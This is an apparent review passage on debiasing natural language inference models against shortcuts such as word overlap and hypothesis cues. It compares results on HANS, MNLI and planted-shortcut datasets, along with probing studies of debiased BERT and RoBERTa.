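The other methods lost between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The smallest of these losses are no larger than the variation between runs of ordinary BERT, but losses of a point or more are too large for that variation to explain. When studies varied the strength of a single method, stronger debiasing raised HANS scores more but also lowered MNLI scores more. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found this when they raised $\gamma$ from 2 to 3 (a value they chose by its HANS score, to match the tuning of Clark and colleagues), as did Jeon and colleagues when they trained their bias experts for longer.

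Debiasing also reduced accuracy more in models weaker than BERT. When He et al. applied the same overlap debiasing to an older network, Decomposable Attention, its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. Karimi Mahabadi et al. trained InferSent, another older model, with debiased focal loss to counter hypothesis cues. It lost almost 11 points on the SNLI test set and gained 4.1 points on the hard subset.

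### Repeat experiments and larger models

HANS scores vary so much between runs that the published gains need to be replicated. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) list the ranges behind their averages on the page for their code. Ordinary BERT ranged from 58.0% to 66.0%, and reweighted BERT from 62.5% to 74.5%. Because these ranges overlap, a debiased model can score below an ordinary one.

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran the published code of earlier methods with six random seeds each and found significant discrepancies from the reported results. The HANS gain fell from 4.4 points to 0.8 for the product of experts of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and from 7.4 to 3.3 for debiased focal loss. The two methods lost 0.6 and 0.8 points on MNLI, slightly more than originally reported. Modarressi and colleagues' own method switches between the product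 and the ordinary loss depending on whether the two models attend to the same words. They describe it as preserving ordinary accuracy, which is roughly true on FEVER, but on MNLI it lost 1.9 points while gaining 5.2 on HANS.

Confidence regularization did better when another group tested it, at least on MNLI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, measured a rise from 83.8% to 84.7% on matched MNLI and from 63.1% to 70.5% on HANS. They used bias-only outputs that Utama and colleagues had released, so the repeat was not fully independent. On FEVER, the method lost a point on ordinary data and 2.7 points on the first version of the challenge set.

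Zhao and colleagues also varied the size of the bias-only model in a product of experts. They targeted the lexical-overlap heuristic and tested on MNLI examples that break it. Ordinary BERT got 28.6% of these right. Using a logistic regression as the bias-only model raised this to 38.9% and lowered accuracy on matched MNLI by 0.3 points. Using a very small BERT instead raised it to 45.3% and lowered matched MNLI accuracy by 3.8 points. Much of the apparent difference between losses in the table may therefore come from differences between bias-only models.

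A larger pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, scored higher on HANS with the ordinary loss than BERT-base did with any of these debiasing losses. Wu and colleagues trained it on unaltered MNLI, and it averaged 75.7%, three points above the best debiased BERT in the table. Training on their Z-Aug data raised the average to 78.7%. On the matched half of MNLI-hard, the same data improved RoBERTa-large by only 0.3 points, whereas it had improved BERT-base by 2.6 points on the development set.

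## How models debiased for one bias score on tests of other biases

A BERT model debiased against word overlap may still rely on cue words in the hypothesis, and its HANS score would not show this. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) debiased BERT-base against three shortcuts, one at a time, and evaluated every model on MNLI and the same eleven other tests.

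### Three targets and eleven tests

Liu and colleagues targeted word overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length. For overlap, they reused the bias-only outputs of Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer. For hypothesis cues, they trained RoBERTa-base on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 60.4% of MNLI's mismatched development set correctly. For length, they used a classifier that received only the lengths of the two sentences, their mean and their difference. It reached 41.3%, about six points above always guessing the most common label. They used each bias-only model with two losses, reweighting and product of experts, and reported the median of three training runs.

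Seven of the tests are adversarial:

- SNLI-hard, the SNLI counterpart of MNLI-hard, has 3,200 pairs.
- Surface patterns has about 370 MNLI pairs in which a word pattern points to the wrong label.
- HANS is the full set of 30,000 template pairs.
- Compositionality has about 650 pairs that strongly mislead a simple model of single words and word pairs.
- Lexical inference has 9,900 pairs whose label depends on a relation between words, such as antonymy.
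- Swapped sentences has 9,800 MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged. A contradiction has to remain a contradiction, and any other pair has to remain something else.
- Length mismatch has 9,800 pairs padded with tautologies such as "and true is true".

The other four, RTE, SICK, SciTail and a diagnostic set, are general NLI datasets that do not target a particular shortcut. The table gives changes from ordinary BERT in points, with tests of the targeted bias in bold. MNLI means the mismatched development set. The last column gives the standard deviation Wu and colleagues measured on the same tests over five runs of ordinary BERT.

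| Test | Ordinary BERT | Overlap, reweighting | Overlap, product | Hypothesis, reweighting | Hypothesis, product | Length, reweighting | Length, product | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | **+0.4** | **−0.4** | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | −3.3 | −3.8 | **+0.8** | **−0.9** | +1.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| HANS | 63.8 | **+5.4** | **+7.2** | +1.9 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −4.3 | 2.3 |
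| Compositionality | 65.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1.4 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.1 | 1.4 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | **+0.4** | **+0.5** | – |
| General average | 58.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | – |
| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.6 | – |

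Debiasing against overlap with a product of experts raised the HANS score from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered the surface-pattern score from 73.9% to 70.1%, the general average from 58.0 to 56.6 and MNLI accuracy from 83.5% to 82.8%. The surface-pattern test is small, so the drop amounts to about 14 pairs, but reweighting produced nearly the same drop, and both methods also lowered the SNLI-hard score. Reweighting raised MNLI accuracy to 84.2%, so a generally worse model does not fully explain the drops on other tests. A model that uses overlap less may rely more on cue words, though these scores cannot establish that.

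Overlap debiasing clearly helped on only one untargeted test, lexical inference, and that test may not be much of an exception. The sentence pairs in it differ by only a few words, and Liu and colleagues note that they easily trigger the overlap heuristic, so we would expect overlap debiasing to help.

Debiasing against hypothesis cues hardly changed scores on the two tests meant to detect reliance on those cues, and the product of experts lowered both scores slightly. The clearest gain was on the compositionality test, which also penalizes reliance on individual words.

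Reweighting by length lowered accuracy to 56.9% on HANS and 80.3% on MNLI, even though the length classifier is barely better than guessing and should have left most training weights about equal. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the length weights by the weights for the other two shortcuts, MNLI accuracy was 84.0%, above ordinary BERT, so the MNLI loss may be specific to the length-only runs. The HANS loss is harder to dismiss because the combined weights also lowered accuracy on HANS, to 54.6%.

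The six models have 34 results in total on untargeted adversarial tests. Accuracy fell in 20 of them, rose in 13 and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were within the usual variation between runs. The evidence that debiasing's gains are narrow is therefore mainly the lack of gains on these tests, along with a few real losses.

A larger model, BERT-large, again did about as well on HANS without debiasing, scoring 70.4%. It also beat ordinary BERT-base on every other test in the study.

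### From hypothesis cues to HANS

Three studies debiased BERT against hypothesis cues and tested it on HANS, with conflicting results. Liu and colleagues found that the product of experts left the HANS score unchanged and that reweighting raised it slightly. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' study, the product of experts raised the score on the hard subset of mismatched MNLI by 1.7 points but lowered the HANS score from 61.9% to 60.4%. Their debiased focal loss had similar effects.

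In the third study, by He and colleagues, hypothesis-only debiasing raised HANS accuracy (converted from F1 scores) from ordinary BERT's 52% to about 67%, close to the 69% reached with overlap features. It lost only 0.2 points on MNLI, far less than the overlap version. He and colleagues say it improved HANS performance less than the overlap version did because a hypothesis-only model captures no overlap bias. That fits the results on the subsequence and constituent pairs, but on the lexical-overlap pairs hypothesis-only debiasing did better, with an F1 of 79.8 on non-entailed pairs against 70.9 for the overlap version.

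The same method did little for the older Decomposable Attention network, whose F1 on non-entailed examples stayed below 9 for all three heuristics. For BERT, He and colleagues trained the debiased models for eight passes over the data and the ordinary one for four, which might account for some of the difference. They do not report how much results varied between runs.

### Debiasing against several biases at once

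Liu and colleagues tried three ways to combine methods that each target one shortcut. Multiplying the three sets of training weights produced the drop to 54.6% on HANS. Putting all three bias-only models into one product of experts gave 61.5% on HANS and 81.2% on MNLI, both below ordinary BERT. Training three reweighted models separately and combining their predictions worked much better. This ensemble reached 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, and it matched or beat ordinary BERT on every test except compositionality, where it was half a point behind.

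The comparison omits an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, which might also have improved some scores. However, ensembling does not reliably improve accuracy on HANS. When Liu and colleagues combined three RoBERTa-large models trained on four merged datasets, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 77.5%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with a single model, perhaps because they did not also target length. They used a joint product of experts to reduce the model's reliance on cues in the hypothesis and on overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. The model gained 1.1 points on the hard mismatched subset and 6.2 on HANS, and lost only 0.1 on mismatched MNLI.

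Changing the data has produced broader gains. Wu and colleagues trained their Seq-Z model on data filtered for several biases together and ran it on the seven test categories of Liu and colleagues. The average score rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. Besides its large gain on HANS, the model improved by 6.3 points on compositionality and 4.1 on surface patterns, but its scores on swapped sentences and the stress tests barely changed. Some of this improvement may again come from the larger training set. With RoBERTa-large, their Z-Aug data raised the average by only 0.9 points.

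Simple data augmentation tends to help most when the added examples resemble the test. Liu and colleagues doubled the MNLI training data by swapping premises and hypotheses, which raised accuracy on swapped sentences by 4.2 points while the HANS score stayed level. Adding paraphrased hypotheses instead raised the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered the general average by 0.3 points.

Some evidence on general datasets is more favourable to debiasing. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with their two debiasing losses and tested it on twelve other datasets. Both losses improved accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten of them, but not on the two MNLI sets. However, they used each dataset's development data to choose the strength of debiasing for that dataset, and ordinary training had no equivalent setting to tune. Liu and colleagues did no such tuning, and all six of their models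 scored below ordinary BERT on average across general datasets.

Removing shortcuts one after another can also lower a model's score on a bias test at first. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the first removal step lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and accuracy rose to 62.3% only after six steps. A single-step version with the same amount of training also reached 62.3%, so removing shortcuts in succession may not have caused the gain. Product of experts with hand-made overlap features scored 69.8%.

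### Low overlap read as non-entailment

HANS tests only complete overlap, where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A model that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment may also treat low overlap as a sign against it. One of the stress tests used by He and colleagues gives slight evidence of this. It appends "true is true", which lowers the share of overlapping words without changing the label. On the entailed pairs in this test, ordinary BERT had an F1 of only 19.2, and debiasing with overlap features lowered it to 15.0. The strange extra phrase may also confuse the model in other ways, as He and colleagues point out.

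Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested the low end directly and called the tendency the reverse bias. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, then sorted the whole of SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. This is the accuracy for five of their seven groups:

| Hypothesis words found in premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
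|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The reverse bias affects a wider part of the scale than the familiar one, but some of it may not be a shortcut. Low-overlap entailments may simply be harder, because a model needs information about word meanings to predict that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside".

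Rajaee and colleagues tried three debiasing methods: training for 20 passes instead of three; further training on 66,000 "forgettable" examples, which a bag-of-words model either never learned or learned and then forgot; and a product of experts whose bias-only model was TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT. All three improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap. On pairs with low overlap, they performed about as well as ordinary training, and the gap between the labels remained.

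None of the three methods uses explicit overlap features. A bias-only model with such features would assign a high probability to non-entailment for low-overlap pairs, so the debiasing loss should in principle discount those pairs too. The experiments of Rajaee and colleagues do not show whether this would reduce the reverse bias. They do indicate that a gain on high-overlap pairs, the only kind HANS can detect, does not necessarily extend to low-overlap pairs.

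The product of experts did produce one large gain elsewhere, on WANLI, a set of NLI examples that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers filtered. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 71.6%, and RoBERTa's rose by almost as much. Rajaee and colleagues do not break the WANLI scores down by label, so it is unclear whether the debiased models were better at telling entailment from non-entailment or just answered "non-entailment" more often.

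### Variation between training runs

The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI were nearly interchangeable on ordinary data. Any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the matched development set, on average. Their accuracy on HANS was as follows:

| HANS pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
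| Subsequence, non-entailed | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |
| All three types, entailed | 93% | 100% | 96–99% | at most 1 point |

The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a standard deviation of 12 points on those pairs contributes a standard deviation of 2 points to the overall score. If two equally good methods have three runs each, their averages will differ by more than 3 points about one time in twenty. The HANS losses from length debiasing and the gains from overlap debiasing are larger than 3 points, but chance could explain the 1.9-point gain from reweighting by hypothesis cues.

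These ranges help explain the surprising result of He and colleagues. Their F1 scores imply that ordinary BERT got about 4% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, slightly below the worst of the 100 runs, and almost none of the subsequence pairs. This unusually weak baseline therefore inflated the gain. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because their hypothesis-only model got about 69% of the same lexical-overlap pairs right, well above the best of the 100 runs.

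Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced the instability to the templates. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy on $N$ examples, across training runs, is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

If runs differed independently on each example, a large test set would give a stable score. Over ten runs of BERT, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.51 points, but independent variation alone would produce only 0.10. Nearly all the variation comes from examples that change together, typically ones from the same template. The standard deviation was 0.24 points on matched MNLI and 0.40 on SNLI-hard, which consists of naturally varied sentences. A two-point gain on a "hard" subset is therefore better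 evidence of a real improvement than the same gain on HANS.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much HANS accuracy depends on when training stops. They chose each run's checkpoint by its score on 80% of HANS and tested it on the remaining 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3% without any debiasing, and the variation between runs hardly changed. Any study that tunes a method on HANS can get this kind of gain.

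Later work suggests that the runs learn different strategies. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuned models fall into separate basins, or low regions, of the training loss. Models that rely on word overlap are mostly in one basin, and models that generalize better are mostly in another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the two kinds of model have similar features in their early layers and different features in their later ones.

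Debiasing does not remove this sensitivity. In *UNMASK* (2026), product of experts raised accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs.

### The two halves of HANS

A model can also raise its HANS score by answering "non-entailment" more readily. The separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs help distinguish this from a better grasp of syntax. The last column of the table gives $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory of how well the model separates the two kinds of pair, regardless of its threshold for answering "entailment". It equals $z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of entailed pairs that the model labels entailment, $F$ is the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels entailment, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

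| Study | Training | Entailed | Non-entailed | HANS overall | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.4 | 25.4 | 61.9 | 1.5 |
| | Product of experts | 96.0 | 36.6 | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 90.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 | 1.2 |
| Rajaee and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 1.6 |
| | Forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 |
| | Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 0.9 |

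All four debiased models have a higher overall score than ordinary BERT, but none has a higher $d'$. The $d'$ values are rough because they pool many templates and depend heavily on small errors when entailed accuracy is near 100%. Still, a lower threshold for answering "non-entailment" would be enough to explain the gains in overall score. The product of experts of Rajaee and colleagues did worst on $d'$. It gained 33 points on non-entailed pairs but lost 27 on entailed ones, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.0%.

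The model that He and colleagues debiased for hypothesis-only bias is a counterexample. On lexical-overlap tests, it kept about 96% accuracy on entailed pairs, and its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from about 4% to 69%. This raises $d'$ from about 0.6 to 2.3, a much larger increase than a change of threshold could produce.

Rajaee and colleagues also checked whether the forgettable examples work by teaching the model exceptions to the overlap rule. They removed all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the 66,000 examples and repeated the training. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell from 55.9% to 50.3%, still far above ordinary BERT's 29.3%. So most of the gain came from examples that do not resemble HANS.

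## Experiments with planted shortcuts and probes of debiased models

A challenge set can show that a debiased model makes fewer errors of one kind, but not which features the model now relies on. Those features are hard to identify on MNLI because nobody has a complete list of the corpus's shortcuts. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) avoided this problem in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by building datasets with shortcuts they designed themselves. Other researchers kept the real data and examined the internal representations of debiased models. They usually found word overlap easier to detect after debiasing than before.

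### Six tasks with two planted shortcuts

In each dataset, a real task feature always determines the label, and two shortcuts also predict it. The debiasing methods target one shortcut, while the other is hidden from them and represents a bias that nobody has noticed.

Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, to limit the influence of pretraining:

- **Greater number:** is the first number of the first sequence larger than the first number of the second?
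- **Sum:** do the first five numbers add up to more in the first sequence than in the second?
- **Factorization:** is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use English sentences and ask whether a premise entails a hypothesis:

- **Lexical inference:** the sentences differ in one word, which is either a synonym or an antonym ("sickness" and "illness").
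- **Logical inference:** the premise lists people walking down a street, and the hypothesis joins some names with "and" and "or".
- **Commonsense inference:** the hypothesis replaces a pronoun in the premise with one of two people, as in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders".

In the number tasks, the targeted shortcut is an extra symbol somewhere in either sequence, a "1" for one label and a "2" for the other. The hidden shortcut is a kind of overlap in which the last numbers of the two sequences match under one label and the second-to-last numbers match under the other. The English tasks also have a targeted shortcut and a hidden one. For lexical inference, the template sentence is "What the group hate most is the …", and the targeted shortcut changes "hate" to "like" in entailed pairs and to "love" in the rest. The hidden shortcut adds "What we think" or "What we believe"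 to the start of each sentence, with the same phrase in both sentences if the pair is entailed and different phrases if it is not.

Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut by its bias probability, which is how often the model's prediction agrees with the label that the shortcut points to. For the targeted shortcut $w_1$, they averaged over the values of the hidden shortcut $w_2$ and the task feature $t$:

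$$p(y' \mid w_1) = \sum_t \sum_{w_2} p(y' \mid w_1, w_2, t)\, p(w_2)\, p(t),$$

where $y'$ is the prediction. The three features are independent of one another in the test data, so a model that ignores the shortcut agrees with it half the time and scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that the shortcut fully determines the prediction, and a score below 0.5 means that the model tends to go against it.

### Reliance on the hidden shortcut after debiasing

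Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT in four ways: ordinary training, example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. They averaged five runs of each. After ordinary training, BERT relied heavily on the targeted shortcut, with bias probabilities from 0.85 to 0.99. Reweighting and product of experts lowered all of these to between 0.47 and 0.50.

The table gives the bias probability for the hidden shortcut, followed by accuracy (in percent) on test examples that contain neither shortcut.

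| Task | Hidden: ordinary | Hidden: reweighting | Hidden: product | Hidden: conf. reg. | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: reweighting | Accuracy: product | Accuracy: conf. reg. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
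| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

In the starkest case, factorization, reweighting lowered the bias probability for the targeted shortcut from 0.979 to 0.501 but raised it for the hidden shortcut from 0.687 to 0.995, while accuracy stayed at chance. A test for the targeted shortcut alone would have made the debiasing look completely successful.

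This may happen because the debiasing losses shrink the contribution of examples that the targeted shortcut solves, and training then reduces the remaining loss with whatever feature is easiest to learn. BERT never learned to factorize, so it could only use the hidden shortcut.

On the greater-number task, which BERT can do, reliance on the hidden shortcut rose only from 0.534 to about 0.6. But a model that can do a task may still rely on the shortcut. On logical inference, the reweighted model got 99.7% of the shortcut-free examples right, yet its predictions still matched the hidden shortcut 90% of the time when the shortcut was present. Lexical inference, which Ravichander and colleagues consider one of the simpler tasks, had a hidden bias probability of almost exactly 1 under both methods.

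Confidence regularization had milder effects in both directions. Reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in three tasks and fell in three, with the largest increase from 0.750 to 0.825. It suppressed the targeted shortcut less reliably. The bias probability stayed at 0.683 on commonsense inference and fell to 0.418 on lexical inference, a slight overcorrection. Accuracy also dropped nine points on the greater-number task and six on sums, although this loss function best preserved accuracy on MNLI. The softened targets may have left the model too little to learn from, as with QQP's question pairs.

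Ravichander and colleagues then varied the lexical-inference data and added a fourth method, which deletes the examples that contain the targeted shortcut. When they mislabeled more of the training examples, ordinary BERT and confidence regularization relied more on the targeted shortcut, and the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Deletion relied most on the hidden shortcut. It also lost the most accuracy as the targeted shortcut became more common, because fewer examples remained. Larger training sets helped reweighting and product of experts ignore the targeted shortcut.

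### Debiasing with no second shortcut

In a second set of experiments, the targeted shortcut was the only one in the data. On the greater-number task, accuracy on shortcut-free examples rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and 95.2% with product of experts. This is how debiasing should work. BERT could learn the task, but the shortcut had kept it from doing so fully until debiasing suppressed the shortcut.

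None of the other five tasks improved much. Product of experts lowered accuracy on sums from 85.3% to 69.8%, and reweighting lowered it on logical inference from 99.9% to 90.0%. Factorization and commonsense inference stayed near 50% under every method, with a best result of 52.8%, because removing every shortcut from a dataset does not give a model an ability it lacks.

The datasets were also small, which must account for some of the failures. BERT trained on 5,000 pairs for each number task and 2,080 for commonsense inference, less than 2% as many as in MNLI. Much larger language models easily resolve pronouns like the one in the sniper example, so the commonsense result mainly reflects BERT's limits. The only larger model that Ravichander and colleagues debiased was DeBERTa-large, on the three English tasks, where it behaved much like BERT. This is too little evidence to establish whether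 a model that can easily do a task would switch shortcuts in the same way.

### Planted shortcuts and natural ones

Planted shortcuts are simpler than real ones. Each dataset had at most two, each was clearly present or absent, and every label was correct. A real corpus has many overlapping cues, most of them weak, and some are tied to the meaning of the sentences. The experiments therefore show that debiasing can shift reliance to another shortcut, but they do not estimate how often this happens on MNLI. Similar limits apply to images. *HullProbe* (2026) describes a method for measuring how much ship classifiers depend on the hull. The method worked on planted shortcuts, but the paper does not present it as ground truth for natural images, whose cues are messier.

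*UNMASK* measures how much models rely on real shortcuts in MNLI. GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove a surface feature while keeping the label, and the researchers recorded how far a model's probability for the label associated with that feature fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten features tested and RoBERTa on six. Neither model depended on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it is a strong sign of contradiction in the data. A model therefore does not necessarily use a cue found in a corpus.

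Debiasing removed much less of this reliance than of the reliance on planted shortcuts. Product of experts reduced the average effect of the features on BERT by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points over three runs. Three versions of retraining on balanced groups of examples reduced the effect by 60% to 62%.

The size of the reduction in measured reliance also predicted HANS scores poorly. One of the three versions, which retrained only BERT's final classification layer, cut measured reliance by 62% but lost 3.4 points on MNLI and gained no robustness. Product of experts cut reliance by less but gained 11 points on HANS. This may be partly because the features included negation and hypothesis length as well as overlap, while HANS tests only overlap.

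### Probing for bias in a model's representations

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested how easily a shortcut can be read from a debiased model's internal representation. This representation is the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes from a sentence pair and passes to the final classifier.

They froze each trained model and collected its representations of many sentence pairs. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict a property of the pair from the representation alone. The properties were complete word overlap, the hypothesis being a subsequence of the premise, and the presence of a negative word (from a list of 27) in the hypothesis. Half of the pairs had the property, so guessing would score 50%.

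A probe's accuracy can be misleading because, given enough data, a probe may memorize its way to a high score. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns. They trained it on the first 2% of the data and counted the bits needed to encode the next batch of labels given its predictions, where confident correct predictions cost few bits and confident errors cost many. They repeated this with growing shares of the data and added up the bits to get $L_{\text{online}}$. The compression score compares this total with the cost of guessing:

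$$C = \frac{|D| \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of examples and $K$ the number of possible answers, here two. Guessing costs one bit per example and gives $C = 1$. A score of 4 means that the probe needed a quarter of a bit per example on average.

These are some of the results for models trained on MNLI, given as percent accuracy on the matching non-entailed part of HANS. "Small bias-only model" means that TinyBERT supplied the bias estimates.

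| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularization, briefly trained bias-only model | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
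| Debiased focal loss, small bias-only model, trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier for a probe to detect, and every debiasing method made it even easier. Across eight debiased models, the gain on the subsequence part of HANS and the gain in compression had a correlation of 0.626. With eight models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The correlations for the six other combinations of dataset and bias ranged from −0.257 (negative words in MNLI) to 0.757 (negative words in SNLI), and five were positive.

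Varying the strength of one method gives stronger evidence. As Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, compression rose for both overlap and subsequence. They also probed the MNLI models for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number. These were about as easy to extract after debiasing as after ordinary fine-tuning, so debiasing had not simply made all information more accessible.

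The pattern has exceptions. Two of the debiased SNLI models improved on the overlap part of HANS while overlap became slightly harder to detect with a probe. Some MNLI models encoded negative words more clearly but did no better on hard examples.

A model also does not necessarily use a property that a probe can read from its representations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes did about equally well whether or not the training task required the property. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that debiasing makes a model's predictions less biased but does not make its representations unbiased. They add that this is not necessarily bad, since information about negation, for example, may help a model generalize.

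### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that the probing result is surprising only if one expects a good model to ignore the shortcut. Some shortcuts are irrelevant to the correct answer, but others help determine it. If a film review says that Spielberg's new film is brilliant, changing the director's name leaves the sentiment the same. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and no one could work that out without knowing whether the hypothesis contains "not".

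Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $F$ be 1 if an example has the feature and 0 if something else stands in its place. Let $C$ be the rest of the example, $Y$ its actual label, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ the labels it would have with and without the feature. For a label $y$ and a context $c$, the probability of necessity is

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_0 \neq y \mid F = 1,\, C = c,\, Y = y\big).$$

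It applies to an example that has both the feature and the label, and gives the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency runs the other way:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_1 = y \mid F = 0,\, C = c,\, Y \neq y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding a feature to an example that lacks both the feature and the label would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues average PS and the probability of necessity (PN) over contexts, and define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$. The director's name and "not" are both spurious by this definition, because neither is enough to determine the label and both therefore have low PS. The name is also irrelevant to the label, so its PN is low, whereas "not" has high PN because it is necessary but insufficient.

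They put word overlap in the same class as "not". For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral. To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the relevant words in 20 sampled examples and labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for "!!", a cue they had planted.

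The estimate for overlap depends heavily on the choice of replacement words. Changing "The actor" to "An actor" also lowers the overlap, but the label stays the same. A language model picks a synonym only occasionally, so most of its replacements change the meaning along with the overlap. GPT-4o wrote the edits in UNMASK specifically to keep the label, and they did so in 45 of the 50 NLI cases that a human reviewer checked. One edit replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "is unknown", which removed the listed trigger words but kept the negation. It is therefore more accurate to call the meaning behind such a cue necessary than to call its surface form necessary.

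### HANS and natural high-overlap pairs

How to test a model depends on whether a feature is irrelevant to the label or necessary for it. If the feature is irrelevant, a tester can change it and check that the prediction stays the same. If it is necessary, changing it should change the prediction, so the tester has to keep it fixed and change the label some other way, as HANS does. The model may then fail because of whatever else changed.

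To illustrate this, Joshi and colleagues compared accuracy on HANS with accuracy on MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise:

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

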